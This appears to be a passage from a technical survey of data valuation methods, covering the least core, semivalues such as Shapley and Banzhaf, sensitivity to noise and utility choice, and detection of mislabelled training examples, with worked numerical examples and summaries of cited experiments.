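The replication makes the result credible for small games, but it provides little evidence about the sample sizes that Theorem 1 requires. For 13 features and δ = Δ = 0.05, the formula gives 6,400 of the 8,192 possible coalitions, while a 1 per cent sample contains 82. For such games, the method evidently needs far fewer samples than the formula gives. It is unknown whether this is also true for 1,000 training points. Neither group reports how equal division would have scored on the same test.

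Yan and Procaccia also worked with 200 synthetic training points, for which computing the exact least core would require evaluating all 2^200 coalitions. Truncated permutation sampling took 2.17 million samples to converge, and group testing would take 11.05 million according to its formula. They gave every method the same budget, from 5,000 to 50,000 samples. For the least core, the formula in Theorem 1, ignoring constants, gives a δ of about 0.2 for the smallest budget and 0.06 for the largest.

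Sampling seems to make harmful players especially hard to identify. Kera and colleagues generated games with 10 or 14 players, in which the harmful players help most coalitions slightly but reduce a large bonus that only strong coalitions earn. They measured how well the egalitarian values separated each type of player from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was 1 for both useful and harmful players with all the coalitions, but with a random 10 per cent of them it fell to 0.98 for useful players and 0.88 for harmful ones. The harm appears in only a few coalitions, so a random sample can easily miss it. A real training set has far too many coalitions to evaluate even 10 per cent of them.

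### Adjusting the values step by step

Linear programs take longer to solve as the sample grows. For this reason, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado found the sampled least core more computationally intensive than the Shapley methods, even with similar numbers of trained models. Gemp and colleagues avoid linear programs by correcting the values a little at a time.

Their simplest algorithm takes a fixed e and starts by dividing v(N) equally. It picks a coalition and checks whether the sum of the members' values, plus e, is at least the coalition's utility. If not, it raises each member's value by an equal share of the shortfall, then adjusts all the values so that they again sum to v(N) and none is negative. It then moves to the next coalition.

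In the three-point example with e = 4, the values start at (14, 14, 14). A and C total 28 but must total at least 36, so each gains 4. Subtracting 2.67 from all three values restores the sum of 42 and gives (15.33, 11.33, 15.33). The same correction for B and C gives (12.22, 12.89, 16.89). If the cycle is repeated, the values converge to (6, 6, 30).

Going through every coalition is impossible for a large game, so a second algorithm uses random batches. Its guaranteed convergence is slow, since halving the bound on the remaining violations takes 16 times as many steps. Both algorithms require e in advance, which means rerunning them with different guesses. The third, the Core Lagrangian, adjusts e along with the values, lowering it while a penalty for violated constraints pushes it back up.

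Gemp and colleagues compared the Core Lagrangian with the sampled linear program on 2,500 random voting games with 100 players. In these games, a coalition wins if its members' combined voting weight reaches a quota. The Core Lagrangian usually left a smaller maximum deficit on a separate sample of 50,000 coalitions when both methods had the same running time. The linear program sometimes did better when the quota was close to half the expected total weight. It also did better in a second test, where a coalition's utility was the sum of the weights on the links between its members.

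Adding up voting weights takes almost no time, so these tests mainly measure the time spent on optimisation. In data valuation, every new coalition requires training another model. Avoiding the linear program helps when training is fast and the sample is large, but it saves relatively little time when each model takes minutes to train.

### Constraint generation

Most of the constraints in the full program have no effect on the solution, so an algorithm can save work by looking for the ones that do. Harris and colleagues use constraint generation, a standard technique for large linear programs:

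1. Start with a few coalitions and compute the egalitarian least core from their constraints alone.
2. Search for a coalition that these values underpay by more than the current e.
3. Add its constraint and solve again. Stop when the search finds no such coalition.

In the three-point example, starting with only the constraints for A, B and C individually gives e = 0 and (14, 14, 14). A and C together get too little, and adding their constraint gives e = 4 and (18, 6, 18), the same wrong answer as in the sampling example. Here the algorithm continues, finds that B and C together get too little, and adds their constraint to reach (6, 6, 30).

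The search is the hard part, because no efficient method can find an underpaid coalition in every game. Harris and colleagues either check random batches or use a language model to suggest coalitions that may be underpaid. Random batches provide a statistical guarantee. If a large enough batch contains no underpaid coalition, such coalitions are probably rare under the sampling distribution. For δ = 0.05, 95 per cent confidence and at most 100 rounds, about 150 coalitions per round are enough. However, there is generally no useful limit on the number of rounds. A related algorithm does have such a limit, and its total number of samples grows as n²/δ, compared with n/δ² for Yan and Procaccia's method. Ignoring logarithms and constants, it needs fewer samples only when δ is below 1/n.

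### Crediting documents in a model's context

Harris and colleagues developed this method to assign credit to the documents placed in a language model's context along with a question. They compute a coalition's utility without a training run, by calling Gemini 3 Flash once to answer the question from the coalition's documents and once to grade the answer.

The experiments used two datasets with 32 questions each and gave the model 10 or 32 documents per question. Every method could check at most 4,096 coalitions, which takes 8,192 calls. With random batches, constraint generation matched or lowered random sampling's deficits with 3 to 17 times fewer calls. Its median on BrowseComp-Plus, a public set of research questions, was about 2,200 calls. Part of this saving comes from the stopping rule, because random sampling always used its full budget. On a typical question with 10 documents, though,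 constraint generation reached the best possible deficit in about 30 to 60 calls, while random sampling needed about 1,000.

Letting the language model choose the coalitions reduced the median number of calls to between 64 and 145, but often made the results less accurate. The deficits ranged from 0.51 to 0.80 of the total reward, and some versions gave no credit to as many as 47 per cent of the documents that were supposed to contain the whole answer. Random sampling missed only 3.6 per cent of these documents, but it gave some credit to 72 per cent of the irrelevant ones, compared with at most 2 per cent when the language model chose. Some labels in BrowseComp-Plus were wrong, so these rates are approximate. Asking the model once for a complete division of the reward gave a deficit within about 20 per cent of random sampling's on BrowseComp-Plus and 10 per cent on the other dataset.

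These savings may not carry over to training data. A language model can read 32 documents and guess which few contain the answer, but it would struggle to guess which 500 of 1,000 training points together receive less than their utility. The problem is also easier when utility is yes/no. If adding documents never turns a right answer into a wrong one, only the minimal successful coalitions need checking, because every other successful coalition contains a minimal one and receives at least as much. This shortcut doesn't work for accuracy, which takes many values.

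### When a few utilities are wrong

Language models that grade answers sometimes make mistakes, as do methods that predict utilities instead of training models. If every utility is wrong by at most d, e* changes by at most d. More generally, Harris and colleagues prove that the change is at most the average error over a randomly drawn coalition. The bound uses the largest such average among all ways of drawing coalitions that give every player the same probability of being included.

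This worst case can be much worse than the error rate suggests. In an example from Harris and colleagues, the players form two equal halves. In the true game, a coalition succeeds if it contains the whole first half. Dividing the reward among those players satisfies every coalition, so e* = 0. Now suppose the estimated utilities also count a coalition as successful if it contains the whole second half. (Their printed formula requires both halves, which would leave e* at zero, but the stated result follows if either half is enough.) Each half can now earn the full reward on its own, so e* rises to 1/2. With 32 players, only about one coalition in 65,000 has the wrong utility, and that share shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows.

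Random sampling has the same difficulty even when every utility is correct. In the true game with 32 players, a uniform sample of 4,096 coalitions has only about a 6 per cent chance of including a coalition, other than the full set, that contains the whole first half of the players. If it includes none, every sampled utility is zero, and the second step divides the reward equally, giving half of it to 16 players who contribute nothing. Yet this division violates only about one constraint in 65,000, so it easily satisfies the condition in Theorem 1.

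## How noise and the choice of utility change the values

An estimated data value can be unreliable for three reasons. The analyst may have sampled too few subsets. Training may be random, so the same subset gets a different score each time. And the analyst has to choose a performance metric, validation data and a learning algorithm, when other reasonable choices would have given different values. More computation reduces the first two errors, because the analyst can sample more subsets and train several models on each. It doesn't help with the third, because the true value is defined only after the analyst makes those choices.

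### Small effects in large subsets

Suppose that going from 500 to 1,000 training points raises accuracy by two percentage points. Each added training point contributes 0.004 percentage points on average. If accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7, roughly 180 times that average contribution. Averaging over 31,000 pairs of runs would only reduce the error to the size of the contribution. In a very small subset, a training point may change accuracy by several percentage points, so the same noise hardly matters.

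Even when training is deterministic, a point's marginal contribution depends on which other points happen to be in the dataset. Kwon and Zou prove that the variance from this source grows with the square of the subset size, while the average contribution usually shrinks. The theorem covers only subset sizes that grow more slowly than the square root of the dataset size, which is about 32 for 1,000 points, so the case against larger subsets is mainly experimental. In one experiment, they flipped 10 per cent of the labels in training sets of 200 points. Correct and mislabeled points had clearly different average contributions to small subsets, but for subsets of more than about 150 points, the confidence bands of the two groups overlapped in all four datasets shown.

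The Shapley value gives the sizes above 150 a quarter of its total weight, although they carried little information about label quality here.

### Semivalues

An analyst who gives up the efficiency axiom can weight the subset sizes differently by using another semivalue. The general formula is:

φᵢ = the sum, over all S ⊆ N without i, of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] × p(|S|) / (n−1 choose |S|)

Here p(k) is the total weight on subsets of size k, and the weights sum to 1. The Shapley value sets every p(k) to 1/n.

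The main semivalues all measure the average amount that point i adds to a random subset of the other points. Each of the other points is included independently with probability t, and the semivalues differ in how they set t. Leave-one-out uses t = 1, so every other point is present. The Shapley value averages over t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The Banzhaf value uses t = 1/2, which makes every subset equally likely.

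Kwon and Zou's Beta Shapley draws t from a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to t^(β−1) × (1−t)^(α−1). With α = β = 1 this is the Shapley value. Raising α moves weight towards small subsets, and raising β moves it towards large ones, with leave-one-out as the limit. If B is the beta function, the weights are

p(k) = (n−1 choose k) × B(k + β, n − 1 − k + α) / B(α, β)

In the three-point example, A's average contributions to subsets of size 0, 1 and 2 are 10, 16 and 2, and C's are 10, 30 and 30.

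| Semivalue | Weights on sizes 0, 1, 2 | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta Shapley, α = 4, β = 1 | 2/3, 4/15, 1/15 | 11.07 | 11.07 | 16.67 | 38.8 |
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 9.33 | 9.33 | 23.33 | 42 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 11 | 11 | 25 | 47 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 30 | 34 |

Only the Shapley values sum to 42, the utility of the full set. The ranking is the same in every row, but the ratio of C's value to A's ranges from 1.5 to 15.

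The Banzhaf value gives every subset equal weight, so with 1,000 points it depends almost entirely on subsets of 450 to 550 points, where contributions are small. In Beta Shapley, Kwon and Zou put the weight on much smaller subsets. Because equal weighting still favors certain subset sizes, the Banzhaf value needs a justification other than neutrality.

### Data Banzhaf and its safety margin

Wang and Jia make that case by asking how much error in the utilities a ranking can survive. They consider pairs of points in which one is consistently better than the other. At every subset size, adding i to a random subset of the remaining points must raise the utility by at least τ more, on average, than adding j. The safety margin is the smallest total error that can reverse the order of at least one such pair, where the total error is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all 2^n subsets.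 The margins are:

- **Leave-one-out:** τ
- **Shapley:** about 0.7 × τ × n for large n
- **Banzhaf:** τ × 2^(n/2 − 1), which no semivalue exceeds

For 200 points, the Shapley margin is about 140τ and the Banzhaf margin about 6 × 10^29 τ. They differ because an error does the most damage on the subsets with the most weight. The Shapley value gives each single-point subset far more weight than each middle-sized one, so a few errors on the single-point subsets are enough to change the ranking, while the Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally.

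Because the theorem covers errors of any kind, including software bugs and deliberate manipulation, its guarantee is weaker than it seems from the huge numbers. The total error also grows with the number of subsets. If the typical error per subset is r, the total is r × 2^(n/2), so the Banzhaf margin only tolerates a typical error of τ/2. For individual training points, τ may be a few thousandths of a percentage point, far below the usual variation between training runs. Wang and Jia acknowledge that a worst-case guarantee may be too strict when the source of the noise is known. They tried to derive the actual noise distribution, but this was intractable even for a regression with a single parameter.

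The condition on pairs is also strict. In the three-point example, C is worth more than A under every semivalue in the table, but A and C each add 10 on their own. The theorem therefore does not apply to this pair for any positive τ.

### Reusing every sample

The Banzhaf value has a practical advantage that may matter more than the theorem. It weights every subset equally, so a point's value is the average utility of the subsets that contain it minus the average utility of those that don't. For A, this is (10 + 12 + 40 + 42)/4 − (0 + 10 + 10 + 40)/4 = 26 − 15 = 11.

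Wang and Jia's estimator draws random subsets, trains a model on each, and computes this difference of averages for every point, so each model helps estimate all n values. For a given limit on the largest error, the number of models grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas estimating each point separately requires about n times as many. They also prove that no sampling distribution allows the Shapley value to be estimated by such a simple difference of averages.

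Like group testing, the estimator averages whole scores, so its error depends on how much the scores vary between subsets. If scores from random halves of a 1,000-point dataset have a standard deviation of one percentage point, training 100,000 models gives a standard error of about 0.006 percentage points. This is larger than the values themselves, which would be around 0.004 in the earlier illustration.

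Wang and Jia tested how training noise affects the values of 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They sampled 50,000 subsets for each method, trained a neural network on each subset with five different random seeds, and calculated five sets of values. The average rank correlation between the five runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. Under leave-one-out and Shapley, fewer than 10 per cent of the images in the top or bottom group stayed there in all five runs. This held for every cut-off up to 50 per cent of the images.

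These results show that Shapley estimates made with this budget are useless for ranking individual images, but they are weaker evidence about the Shapley value itself. For 2,000 points, 50,000 subsets amount to only 25 random orders, so each Shapley estimate averages 25 noisy differences. Each Banzhaf estimate compares two averages of about 25,000 scores, which makes the training noise about 30 times smaller. Training noise would barely affect the Shapley value either if every subset were included. With n training points, the noise in the value would have a standard deviation about 2/n times that of a single score. For 1,000 points and a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, that is 0.001 percentage points.

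All five runs behind the correlation of 0.856 used the same subsets, so an error caused by the choice of subsets would be the same in each run and could not lower the correlation. The experiment therefore shows that the Banzhaf estimates are robust to training noise, but not that they are close to the true Banzhaf values.

### Noise and the least core

The least core isn't a semivalue, so the safety-margin theorem doesn't apply to it. Wang and Jia tested it separately on 200 points from the CPU dataset and 500 images from CIFAR-10. They sampled 2,000 subsets and compared the ranking from a few training runs per subset with a reference ranking from 50 runs per subset. Data Banzhaf was much more stable than the least core and all the other methods on both datasets over a wide range of noise levels. Wang and Jia note that such a comparison reflects the methods used to estimate the values as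 well as the values themselves.

There is good reason, though, to expect noise to affect the least core more than semivalues. Semivalues average over errors, while the least core depends on the tightest constraints, and a training run that scores high by chance tightens a constraint. Suppose A's utility in the three-point example is measured as 13 instead of 10. The egalitarian least core changes from (6, 6, 30) to (7.5, 7.5, 27), so C loses 3 because of an error in a model that wasn't trained on C. The same error lowers C's Shapley value by 0.5 and its Banzhaf value by 0.75.

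### When providers supply random batches

Jia and Pei separate the variation between a provider's random batches from the error caused by sampling too few orders of the providers. In one experiment, ten providers each held records of white wines from a different range of alcohol content. Jia and Pei repeatedly drew a batch from every provider, estimated the Shapley values from random orders, and averaged the results over the draws.

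From a baseline of 10 draws and 100 orders per draw, increasing the number of draws tenfold reduced the variance of the estimated average values by 89 per cent, while increasing the number of orders per draw tenfold reduced it by only 38 per cent. On a synthetic dataset, the two reductions were nearly equal, at 92 and 88 per cent. An analyst who keeps adding orders for a single batch may therefore estimate that batch's value very precisely and still know little about the provider.

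Using too few orders also distorts the measured variance, because the differences between draws then include estimation error. This can make a provider's contribution look less steady than it is.

Fresh records may be expensive, so Jia and Pei also tried drawing one pool from each provider and resampling from it. With a limit of 2,500 records and 100 orders per draw, 50 resampled draws gave a variance 91 per cent lower than four fresh draws. But resampling can't add information that the pool lacks. With 1,000 orders per draw, going from 50 to 200 resampled draws brought no improvement. The variance between resamples also doesn't include variation between pools, so it can understate how much a provider's value would change with new records.

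### Choices that the task leaves open

An analyst with unlimited computation would still have to decide what v(S) means. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson argue that the learning task settles much less of this than people assume. The task requires a model trained on the full dataset. It usually says nothing about what the algorithm should do with three examples, yet the Shapley value gives such subsets a lot of weight. They examine three choices that leave the final model unchanged:

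- **Small subsets.** A linear regression with 100 input variables has no unique solution on fewer than 100 records. The analyst could switch to a regularized regression for these subsets or treat them as untrained. OpenDataVal, a widely used software package, by default ignores subsets with fewer than five points.
- **The scale of the score.** Mean squared error and its square root rank models identically, but they divide credit differently. Reducing the squared error from 25 to 16 is a gain of 9, and reducing it from 4 to 1 is a gain of 3. On the square-root scale, both are gains of 1.
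- **The cost of errors.** A score called net benefit subtracts false positives from true positives, with a weight that reflects how costly a false alarm is. This cost is often uncertain.

A biased analyst can exploit this freedom with little extra computation. Once the analyst has recorded average scores by subset size, trying another threshold for "too small" requires no further training. The weight on errors is even easier to manipulate. Because the Shapley value is linear in the utility, a group's total value changes linearly with the weight on false positives, so one end of the plausible range always gives that group its highest total.

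Diehl and Wilson measured how much the rule for small subsets could change payouts on three classification and two regression datasets. The rules differed only in the size below which a subset counted as untrained, up to 10 per cent of the data. Payouts were scaled to average one unit. On a credit dataset, the median person's Shapley payout differed by about 5 units between the best and worst rules, and some people's differed by as much as 15.

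These ranges show what a manipulator could achieve, and two honest analysts would typically disagree by less. Measuring the ranges relative to the average payout can also exaggerate the effect, because that average is close to zero when a model barely beats its baseline. The filtering results don't have this problem. If an engineer deletes the lowest-valued 10 per cent of points, the choice of utility determines whether between 2 and 5 per cent of the whole dataset is kept or deleted, which is a large share of the deletions.

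Data Banzhaf was much more stable than Data Shapley when the rule for small subsets changed, because it gives those subsets almost no weight. It was about as unstable as Data Shapley when either of the other two choices changed. Leave-one-out ignores small subsets, and its ranking stays the same under any change of scale because all of its comparisons start from the same full model. However, it has serious problems with redundant data. Beta Shapley with a large α should be especially sensitive to the rule for small subsets, so reducing one kind of noise can make this arbitrary choice matter more.

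### Accuracy or F1?

*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) compares values based on accuracy with values based on the F1 score, which rewards finding the positive cases without too many false alarms. Both are standard scores for the same classification tasks. The table shows the rank correlation between the two sets of values for five of the paper's eight datasets. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse.

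| Dataset | Shapley | Beta Shapley (4, 1) | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | −0.17 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | −0.44 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

On the credit data, a point with a high Shapley value for accuracy tends to have a low one for F1, with a correlation of −0.47 between the two. Sampling error can weaken a correlation, but it wouldn't make one this negative.

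Very small subsets are a likely cause. Suppose 30 per cent of the validation examples are positive. A model trained on a single example will probably predict that example's label for everything. If the example is positive, the model's accuracy is 30 per cent and its F1 is 0.46. If it is negative, accuracy is 70 per cent and F1 is zero. The two metrics therefore rank the examples in opposite orders. The influence of very small subsets would also explain why the Banzhaf value usually does better, although it doesn't on the Pol dataset.

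Tamine and colleagues also offer a way to check in advance how much a dataset's ranking depends on the choice of utility. They plot each training point using its values under two basic utility functions as coordinates. Any weighted sum of those functions corresponds to a direction in the plane, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. Changing the weights rotates the direction, and two points swap places when it passes the perpendicular to the line between them. Most rotations leave the order nearly unchanged if the points lie close to a straight line, but even a small rotation can swap many pairs if they form a round cloud.

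The plot is exact for a trade-off between two fixed goals, such as making a language model both helpful and harmless. Comparing accuracy with F1 requires an approximation because F1 is a ratio. The approximation starts from a model that never predicts "positive", and at that point it doesn't penalize F1 for false alarms. Tamine and colleagues report that it works adequately in their tests. They use the plot to calculate a robustness score, and suggest that a semivalue can't meaningfully value a dataset if the ranking it gives changes too much between equally valid utilities.

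### Preprocessing, class balance and DValCards

Decisions made before training can also change the values. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A Case for Data Valuation Transparency via DValCards*, removed entries from nine complete tabular datasets and then handled the gaps in 12 common ways, such as deleting incomplete rows or filling in the average. The rankings changed under every valuation method they tested, including Banzhaf. On survey data about contraception, the correlation between the Shapley rankings from dropping incomplete columns and those from filling in the gaps statistically was only 0.32.

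That example is fairly extreme, since 30 per cent missingness makes the two treatments produce quite different data. Some of the disagreement may also be sampling error, which a second run with the same treatment would reveal. Still, an engineer would normally consider the choice of treatment routine and might not think to report it.

The study also found that deleting the lowest-valued 20 per cent of points worsened the class balance in most datasets. In a dataset of climate simulations, 91.3 per cent of the runs succeeded and the rest crashed. Two Shapley estimators gave the crashes lower values, so deleting low-valued points made the rare class rarer. This is understandable when the score is accuracy on similarly unbalanced data, because a model can score well by nearly always predicting success. A class-wise version of the Shapley value, designed to separate a point's effect on its own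 class from its effect on others, kept the balance fairly constant. On German credit data, deleting low-valued points also tended to reduce the share of women.

Naggita and LaChance propose that anyone who uses data values should publish a DValCard, a short document that records the data, preprocessing, valuation method, score, intended use and the effects of acting on the values. Their sample card covers 1,600 handwritten digits, with each digit from 0 to 9 making up about 10 per cent. After they removed the lowest-valued fifth, the digit 4 made up 3.3 per cent of the remaining data and the digit 5 made up 0.2 per cent. On the card, they warn against using these values to select training data, because accuracy fell.

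A card like this would have exposed the problem before anyone deployed the model. It would help less in a dispute over payment, because a seller could see which imputation method the buyer used, but not what the seller would have earned under another method or which method was right.

### Is relativity a good enough reply?

The obvious reply to these criticisms is that data values were meant to depend on the choice of utility, as Ghorbani and Zou said from the start. Accuracy and F1 measure different aspects of performance, so they can give the same record different values. A hospital that cares mostly about missed diagnoses should value its records differently from one that cares mostly about false alarms.

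This answer works well when the choice reflects a real difference in purpose, but much less well for the threshold below which a subset counts as untrained, or for the choice between squared error and its square root. Stating the task more carefully usually won't settle these choices, because every option leads to the same final model. Diehl and Wilson conclude that whether the axioms are fair depends on whether the people affected agree on how to define and score the counterfactual cases.

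Measuring utility in money would remove some of the freedom in choosing it. A dollar amount can't be replaced by its square root, and the rule for small subsets would have to reflect what someone with only 80 records could have earned. That amount is well defined, though it may still be uncertain.

The remaining freedom in choosing a utility function matters more when values set payments to sellers than when they guide data cleaning. An engineer cleaning a dataset can delete the suspicious points, retrain and see whether the model improves on fresh data, but a seller has no similar way to check whether a payment was right. The parties should therefore fix the utility function before anyone calculates a value, and the analyst should report how much each payment changes under the main alternatives. If the alternatives differ only in how they score the models, this takes little extra computation,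 because the analyst can save every trained model's predictions and rescore them without retraining.

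## Finding mislabelled and corrupted examples

A wrong label pushes a model towards wrong predictions on similar inputs. Adding a mislabeled point to a subset of the training data often lowers validation accuracy, so the point tends to have a low or negative Shapley value. An engineer can sort the training points by value and check their labels, starting with the lowest. Such points are often hard to find with leave-one-out values, because the correctly labeled points around a bad one can outvote it when all the data are present. In the earlier nearest-neighbour example, the mislabeled point had a leave-one-out value of zero but a Shapley value of −1/6.

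To test a method, researchers take a dataset with labels they trust, flip a known share of them and compute the values. They inspect the points from the lowest value up and count how many flipped labels they find. Checking a random 20 per cent of the points finds about a fifth of the errors, so a useful method has to find more than that with the same number of checks.

### The first tests and a replication

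Ghorbani and Zou ran this test on three datasets in 2019, using 1,000 separate examples to compute the values.

| Data | Model | Training points | Flipped labels | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | Naive Bayes | 3,000 | 600 | similar to random |
| Flower photographs | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 100 | worked reasonably well |
| Fashion-MNIST (shirts and T-shirts) | Small neural network | 1,000 | 100 | similar to random |

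Shapley values, estimated with TMC-Shapley, found the flipped labels with the fewest inspections on all three. The one-pass approximation, G-Shapley, gave similar results.

They also added white noise to 10 per cent of 1,000 photographs of dogs and fish. As they added more noise, the average value of the noisy images fell relative to that of the clean ones. But a difference in averages doesn't show that the values can be used to identify individual noisy images.

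Yan and Procaccia tested the least core on 1,000 Enron emails, with 20 per cent of the labels flipped and a budget of 5,000 coalitions. Correcting labels in order of least-core value improved the model much faster than correcting them at random. They compared the least core only with random choice, so the result doesn't show whether it beats the Shapley value. The budget was also small. Ignoring constants, the formula in their Theorem 1 gives a δ of about 0.45 for 5,000 coalitions, so nearly half of the constraints could fail.

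In 2023, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado repeated the experiment with 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the labels flipped. They couldn't reproduce the result with accuracy as the score, but they could with F1 and with average precision, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. But TMC-Shapley matched or beat the least core on both of those scores and detected about 50 per cent more of the flipped labels. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado suspect that 5,000 coalitions were too few for the least core. Their experiment also differed from the original, whose code added noise to the emails' inputs. They took the noise to be a bug and left it out.

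Noisy inputs were harder to find than flipped labels. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado added noise to a fifth of 200 synthetic training points and looked at the 20 per cent with the lowest values. Even with noise of three standard deviations, fewer than half of these points were noisy, for both the least core and TMC-Shapley, though this was better than the 20 per cent expected by chance. The dataset may partly explain the result, since its labels are random draws and some of the clean points look mislabelled too.

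### Class-wise Shapley values

Overall accuracy can hide the damage that a wrong label does. A picture of a truck labeled "car" may improve the model's predictions for trucks or cars by accident and make the other class worse, so that total accuracy hardly changes. Schoch, Xu and Ji (2022), in *CS-Shapley*, proposed a utility function that treats the two classes differently. When it values a point with label y, it uses

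v = a(in) × exp(a(out))

Here a(in) is the number of correct predictions for validation examples with label y, divided by the size of the whole validation set. a(out) is defined the same way for examples with any other label, so the two add up to ordinary accuracy.

Suppose there are 100 validation examples, 50 in each class, and the model gets 40 right in each. Adding one training point raises the number correct in its own class to 42 and lowers the number in the other class to 39. A second point, added instead, does the reverse, giving 39 in its own class and 42 in the other. Both points raise overall accuracy by one percentage point, but under the class-wise function the first raises v by 0.024 and the second lowers it by 0.003, which makes the second look suspicious.

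The class-wise Shapley value of a point with label y is its Shapley value among the points with that label, averaged over many random draws of points from the other classes. Schoch and colleagues prove that their utility function is essentially the only one with two properties they consider desirable. The proof assumes that the function is a product of an in-class term and an out-of-class term, and does not determine the base of the function's exponential.

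A test of class-wise Shapley used nine datasets with 20 per cent of the labels scrambled and measured the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of inspected points that are mislabeled, and recall is the share of mislabeled points found so far. Inspecting points in a random order scores about 0.2, and a perfect order scores 1. With logistic regression, class-wise Shapley had the highest score on the seven datasets with two classes, but not on the two with more. Its lead over TMC-Shapley was often small, such as 0.785 against 0.779 on the CPU dataset. Leave-one-out scored between 0.15 and 0.37.

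Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024), in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation*, repeated the tests 20 times and added the least core and Data Banzhaf. TMC-Shapley usually matched or beat class-wise Shapley, which clearly won on only two datasets. Both had very unbalanced classes, and in one, 95.5 per cent of the examples had the same label. In their summary, they still recommend class-wise Shapley for finding corrupted labels, but these results support that advice mainly for unbalanced data.

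The replication also weakens the original explanation. Semmler and de Benito Delgado counted the points that raised overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on their own class. These points were fairly common in four datasets, but their frequency had no clear relationship to how much class-wise Shapley helped.

Data Banzhaf was the best method for identifying highly influential points in most of their tests, but it did poorly at finding wrong labels. Their tentative explanation is that small subsets contain few corrupted points, while in large subsets each corrupted point has a negligible effect. The budget could also have contributed, since Data Banzhaf and the least core each used 5,000 subsets, about a hundredth of what the other Shapley-type methods used. With more subsets, the solvers for the least core often failed to converge.

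### Detectors that need less training

Other detectors need far fewer trainings than permutation sampling because they look for disagreement between a label and a model's prediction:

- Small-loss selection trains one model and flags the points with the highest loss.
- Area under the margin (AUM) records how far the model's score for the given label exceeds its highest score for any other label, and averages this over the course of training. Mislabeled points tend to have low averages.
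- Confident learning splits the data into several parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others. It uses the predicted probabilities to estimate how often each true class receives each label.
- Data-OOB trains many models on random resamples of the data and scores each point with the models that were not trained on it.

None of these methods needs a separate, clean validation set. Like Shapley values, they depend on the model. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes the choice of model as crucial to detection.

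In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) had every detector select as many examples for inspection as there were wrong labels. No method was best in every setting. The most reliable one averaged a single model's predicted probabilities over training, then compared the average for the given label with the highest average among the other labels. Most methods other than confident learning gained nothing from holding data out. The benchmark covers only scores from conventional training, so it doesn't include retraining-based Shapley values.

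Confident learning can require a lot of computation compared with other methods in this group. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compared it with an audit that needs only the trained model. For a small image model, confident learning required four more training runs and about 23 minutes on a graphics processor, while auditing 5,000 examples took 14 seconds. When the label errors were concentrated in particular pairs of classes, the audit was better at separating right from wrong labels in every run.

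Zhang and colleagues compared several data-valuation methods on 12 datasets with 5 per cent of the labels flipped. They measured F1, which here combines the precision and recall of the inspection. These are the averages over the 12 datasets:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley, share of votes | 0.33 |
| Influence function | 0.30 |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 0.25 |
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley, right or wrong | 0.21 |
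| Nearest-neighbour Banzhaf, right or wrong | 0.17 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.10 |
| Random | 0.05 |

The differences between neighbouring rows shouldn't be taken too seriously. The reported precision and recall are consistent with runs that had only 11 flipped labels and 22 inspected points. If so, finding one more label raises F1 by 0.06, and the highest possible score is 0.67. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much more convincing. Influence functions did surprisingly well, given that they approximate leave-one-out values. They usually measure changes in loss, which responds to small changes in the model that leave accuracy the same, so leave-one-out's poor record may be largely due to using accuracy as the score.

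The first and fourth rows differ only in the utility function. In the first, utility is the share of neighbours that vote for the right label, so a mislabelled point near a validation example always lowers it. In the fourth, utility is 1 if the majority is right and 0 otherwise, so a mislabelled point that is outvoted does not lower it. Zhang and colleagues changed the labels of the lowest-valued points. With the vote-share version, accuracy often stayed the same at first, because many of the errors it found had little effect. Their Banzhaf version found fewer flipped labels, but changing the labels of its lowest-valued points improved accuracy significantly. An engineer who wants a correct dataset should prefer the vote-share version, but one who can check only a few points and mainly wants a better model may prefer the Banzhaf version.

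Other recent tests show how much the results depend on the data. *Losing is for Cherishing* (2025) flipped 20 per cent of the labels in samples of 1,000 points. Shapley-based methods did very well on Fashion-MNIST, but Data Shapley and nearest-neighbour Shapley dropped quickly in performance on CIFAR-10. *From Points to Coalitions* (Xiao, Dou and colleagues, 2025) divided each dataset among 100 players. On CIFAR-10, Data Shapley's F1 was 0.13 with 5 per cent noise, against 0.11 for random choice, and 0.25 with 15 per cent noise, against 0.19. Nearest-neighbour Shapley did slightly better, at 0.14 and 0.28.

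These results give little reason to compute a retraining-based Shapley value if the only goal is to find wrong labels. A loss or margin score from a single training run is a better starting point, and the nearest-neighbour version can be added with little extra compute if clean validation data are available.

### Rare but correct examples

A data value depends on a point's input and label, which don't show whether the label is correct. Suppose a photograph of a dog looks exactly like a photograph of a cat. If the dog photograph is correctly labelled "dog", it gets the same value as the cat photograph would if someone mislabelled it "dog". Every automatic detector has this limitation, and only someone with more information about the animal can tell the two cases apart.

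Correct records of unusual patients can also receive low values. If a rare form of a disease affects two of 1,000 validation patients, a correct record of it can raise overall accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points through better predictions for those two. The record may also cause enough errors on patients with similar symptoms but a different disease to make its value negative. In a related case, crashes in Naggita and LaChance's climate simulations received low values.

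Loss-based scores can also flag correct examples, because a model has a high loss on those it finds hard. Low-valued points are therefore candidates for inspection rather than deletion, since deleting a correct record may remove the only example of its kind, while checking it wastes only a few minutes of a doctor's time.

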